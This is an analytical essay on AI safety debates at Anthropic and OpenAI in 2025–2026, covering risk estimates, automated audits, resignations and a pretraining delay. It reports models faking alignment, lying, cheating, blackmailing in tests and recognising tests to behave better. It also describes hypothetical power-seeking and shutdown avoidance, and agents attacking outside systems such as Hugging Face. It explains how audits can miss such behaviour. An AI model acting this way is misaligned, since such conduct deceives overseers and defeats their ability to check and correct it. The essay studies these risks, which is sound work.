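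A weaker commitment remains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that he believes people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This reverses the burden of proof. The 2023 wording required the company to have evidence before it ruled out the pessimistic scenarios, whereas now someone has to convince the company that safety is impossible, much as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to show that the cold was dangerous.

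The practical change may be smaller than the change in wording. Anthropic kept training larger models while the earlier commitments were in force, and it never said that uncertainty alone was a reason to stop. But a rule tied to test results binds people even if they still want to continue, which a promise to stop if they change their minds does not do.

### Hubinger and Leike on the same evidence

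Two of Anthropic's senior alignment researchers published their views within about two months of each other. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after long reflection over those a typical person would. He expected Anthropic to succeed if alignment was only as hard as building the steam engine. But he saw little evidence that it was easier than the Apollo program, because researchers had not yet met the problems that could make it that hard.

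Supervising a system smarter than its supervisors is one such problem. People can still read what today's models do, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct it if it isn't. Another problem is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will keep doing so when nobody can check. Some models have already pretended to be aligned, but they were easy to catch because they often wrote down their real reasons.

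In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would become a catastrophic problem. He revisited them in the 2025 post.

| Cause of misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early training on text produces a model with bad goals of its own | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a bad character that the model has learned to imitate | 10–15% | No new figure |
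| Training on long real-world tasks rewards a model for seeking resources and power | 20–25% | No new figure, but still his greatest concern |

The good news about early training only slightly lowers the overall risk. If the three causes are independent and each estimate is at the middle of its range, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem was 37% in 2024. Lowering only the first estimate reduces it to 34%.

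Hubinger expects bad characters to become harder to detect. Many misbehaving models today resemble AI villains from fiction and do obvious things such as blackmail. A more capable model could instead act as it predicts a real superintelligence would, and conceal its aims.

Hubinger worries more about long tasks. A model trained to run a business for months could earn more reward by gathering money and influence and by avoiding shutdown. If it also learned to pretend to be aligned, its good results would hide its goals, and training would no longer correct them. Companies had done little of this training when he wrote, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence of how models trained this way would behave.

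In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike described the same models more hopefully. Early in 2025, AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. Several of the new models lied or cheated, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. By January 2026 he thought the memo had been too pessimistic. Anthropic's September 2025 model was much better aligned than the ones it had released in May, and its November model was better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data had reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour to almost nothing in tests.

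Leike became more worried when the models got worse and more hopeful when they improved, as someone with calibrated beliefs would. The expansion of reinforcement learning was also a real test, because nobody knew beforehand whether developers could control its side effects.

Leike and Hubinger agree that current models are fairly well aligned and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. They disagree about how much the recent progress will help. Leike expects models to improve gradually until one can take over alignment research. Hubinger supports automating that research, but thinks people must work on the hard problems now, because they may have to solve some of them before they can trust the automated researcher, and because a race could leave too little time at the end.

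Hubinger and Leike work for the same company and have similar incentives, so their employer can't explain this difference. Hubinger thanked Leike for comments on his post.

### How an automated audit works

Leike's main evidence came from automated audits, which he called very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available. An audit uses three AI models:

1. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate. For example, the model under test might be a shopping assistant on an illegal market, or might face shutdown unless it harms people.
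2. The auditing model plays out the scenario and tries to get the other model to misbehave.
3. A third model reads the record and judges how badly the tested model behaved.

Audits can cover far more situations than human testers could, and developers can repeat them on every new model. But a model may behave well only because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed some training data that had made the model much more suspicious of tests. The resulting model was less aware of tests and better behaved, so Leike concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement. He said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

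Using audits to guide training also makes the audits overstate how much the model has improved. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, of which audits can detect 80. If developers remove 90% of the detectable habits, the audits will find only 8, but the model will still have 28. If they repeat the process, the audits will find about one, and the model will have about 21. The number of habits the audits find will have fallen by 99%, but the total will have fallen by only 79%. Further training of this kind can remove almost none of the remaining habits, because the audits can't detect nearly all of them.

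Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model misbehaved in 0.3% of audits, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 audits, yet a million similar conversations would include about 3,000 failures. Audits are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so ordinary use should produce less of it, except in situations the auditors didn't imagine. And if the auditor, the judge and the tested model are all versions of Claude, they may share blind spots.

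The improvement Leike reported may still be real. He said that other tests and users' impressions also suggested it. But an audit can't show whether a model will stay aligned when people can no longer understand its work.

### Warnings from inside the companies

Amodei was less reassuring than Leike that January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", though he stressed that AI might advance more slowly than he imagined. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned over AI safety and conflicts with the organisation's values, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*.

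In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Amodei, Olah and Leike signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask any company to slow down.

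Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post in which he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

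Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to find one. His reply is consistent with his post from the previous November, where he wrote that the hard part of alignment remained untested. It is harder to reconcile with Leike's account of an automated alignment researcher "in sight", though Hubinger may not count an intention to build one as a plan.

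Paul Christiano, an adviser to the US government who had written an influential safety paper with Amodei in 2016, gave another warning that week. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano, who was then joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, also said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of 'catastrophic' loss of control*.

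All three men thought the danger was serious, but Coxon left the industry, Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Christiano joined OpenAI's board. Their choices depended more on whether they thought they could reduce the risk from inside the industry than on how high they thought it was.

### What changed at Anthropic

Amodei's position changed during the summer. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. One reason was that progress had sped up sharply because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced Amodei that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6–12 months. Incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, but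 less severe, had happened at Anthropic.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act independently in any important way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk, so his argument for slowing down depends on a belief that alignment is tractable.

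Anthropic acted on this belief in November, when it postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This restricts internal use, which outsiders rarely see.

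The delay did not affect models already on sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applied only to pretraining, so other research and development could continue. The new model might still come out less than six weeks late.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. But six weeks is less than an eighth of the shorter of the two periods that he thought would greatly reduce the risk.

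Even a short delay could be worthwhile if he is right. Suppose that an extra year would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, and that the risk would fall evenly over the year. A six-week delay would then reduce it by about 0.6 percentage points, a large benefit for such a short wait. However, this assumes that the whole industry slows down. If only Anthropic does, the delay mostly makes its own models safer, and a competitor may release a dangerous one first.

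Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had caused the delay. The company was holding itself to a higher standard than before, which suggests that its leaders' beliefs about risk affected a training decision. But earlier in 2026, when senior employees were already warning of catastrophe, Anthropic had kept releasing more capable models.

### The charge of motivated reasoning

*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that people at AI companies have used safety to justify work that mainly made AI more capable. The essay calls their tradition "pragmatic alignment". Its members judged a project by whether it would do more for alignment than for AI capabilities. That depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe, so a researcher who wants to do the work can usually imagine a future in which it helps.

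The essay's main example is the "overhang" argument that faster progress now can make later progress slower and safer. If companies use up the easy improvements early, for instance, fewer will be left for a sudden leap. This could be true of any single ingredient of progress, as long as another ingredient limits overall progress. But different people used the argument to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and better ways of drawing out models' abilities, each assuming that some other ingredient would remain scarce. If they all speed up their own part, no scarce ingredient will be left to slow overall progress.

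Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 before founding Anthropic. According to the essay, he justified larger models partly by saying that safety research needed them. Anthropic made a similar case in 2023, saying that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted to a difficult trade-off, because research on the most advanced models could also speed up the release of dangerous ones.

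The essay's author acknowledges that it is hard to know why any one person accepted an argument, and isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. The author also admits to once voting down a forum post that criticised OpenAI, probably out of fear of alienating the company, which is evidence that social pressure affected at least one researcher's public judgements. But a convenient argument can still be correct, and the claim that safety researchers would need capable models has held up fairly well, since weak-to-strong training and automated audits both depend on them.

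A more specific criticism is that Anthropic's leaders have a reason to believe alignment is of intermediate difficulty, because the company's strategy makes most sense in that case. If alignment is trivial, the world doesn't need a company devoted to safety at the front of the field, and if it is impossible, the company shouldn't build advanced AI at all. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Amodei has to believe careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify the company's strategy, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

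The company has sometimes interpreted evidence in its own favour. In one incident on Calvin's list, it told Congress that Claude's attacks on outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

Staff can also have reasons to make AI look more dangerous. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the company's blackmail experiment was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The blackmail did happen in the test, but researchers who choose experiments for their persuasive power may give the public a poor idea of how often models misbehave.

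### Anthropic's reasons and what they cost

Amodei answers these criticisms with what he calls a "race to the top". He thinks powerful AI will be built whether or not Anthropic takes part, and that the size of the risk depends on how companies build it. A successful company that takes precautions can show others that the precautions are affordable and push them to do the same. For example, when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

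He argues that this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, but admits that it works to some extent when Anthropic is behind and that staying ahead speeds up the competition. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment tactic but worries that some applicants may praise a practice only to show that they would fit in.

Whether the strategy helps depends on how much Anthropic's example lowers the risk of catastrophe and how much the extra competition raises it, and nobody has measured either effect. Suppose its example lowers the probability by four percentage points. Compared with a world without Anthropic, the company makes the world slightly safer if competition adds three points, but more dangerous if it adds five. Every precaution Anthropic takes could be sincere and useful in both cases.

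Amodei gave Calvin a list of decisions from the previous year that he said had been costly:

- The company supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was politically unpopular.
- It placed very strict limits on what its models would do in biology, after trials suggested that they could help people make weapons.
- It delayed the release of Claude Mythos.
- It clashed with the US defence department over the use of its models.
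- It supported limits on exports of AI chips and refused to sell to companies based in China.
- It contributed 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a substantial amount and rejects the idea that they were schemes for its own advantage. He thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Calvin lists contrary evidence, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a draft law that would have overridden significant parts of state regulation. Amodei regards the spending as ordinary business that began before his call to slow down.

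As with MIRI and Garriga-Alonso, these costs are better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere than that they judge the difficulty of alignment correctly.

The money at stake has also grown. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. Investors had already paid for their shares by then, but the announcement could still lower the value of the shares that he and his staff held.

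Coxon's resignation is rare evidence of what one employee believed when he had less to gain. He left two months before he would have received his first shares, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes his warning more credible, though he must have formed his view while he still expected the shares.

Hubinger said much the same about the risk while still employed at Anthropic, so the company's incentives evidently don't prevent senior staff from believing that alignment is hard, or from saying so in public. Those incentives may have more influence on the belief that the world is safer if Anthropic keeps building. Coxon and Hubinger disagree about that belief, and the company's income depends on it.

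Outside evaluators could reduce the need to trust the company's judgement. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees' so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz. Evaluators can tell whether a company follows its own rules, but they don't know how to align a superintelligence either, and they can't stop a release unless someone gives them that power.

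### Do researchers' views depend on where they work?

If working for an AI company makes people too optimistic, company researchers should have different views from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research, so they are only indirect evidence of what the researchers thought about alignment.

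Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. The people who were most hopeful about what AI could do also tended to be more worried about it. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were largely academics.

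This is consistent with company researchers favoring beliefs that make their work seem important, since believing that progress is rapid and believing that the technology is dangerous both do that. It isn't consistent with them simply believing whatever is comfortable. Some participants also pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate their progress to investors.

Experience could also explain the gap. One participant said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics have incentives too. Several participants said that criticism earns respect at universities and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crank.

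Selection could produce the same difference even if no one changed their mind. Suppose that 100 university researchers expect rapid progress and 100 don't, and that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second leave to join AI companies. Believers will then make up 80% of the companies' researchers but only 40% of those who stay in universities. Participants at the companies said that something like this happens and that "deep believers" leave academia to join them.

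The sample is also small and unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. The researchers found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher devised the categories for the answers, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted participants' positions for the main comparisons.

Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed jobs to separate selection from an employer's influence. The four former company researchers had mixed views about the path to automation, but nobody had recorded what they thought before they joined or when they left.
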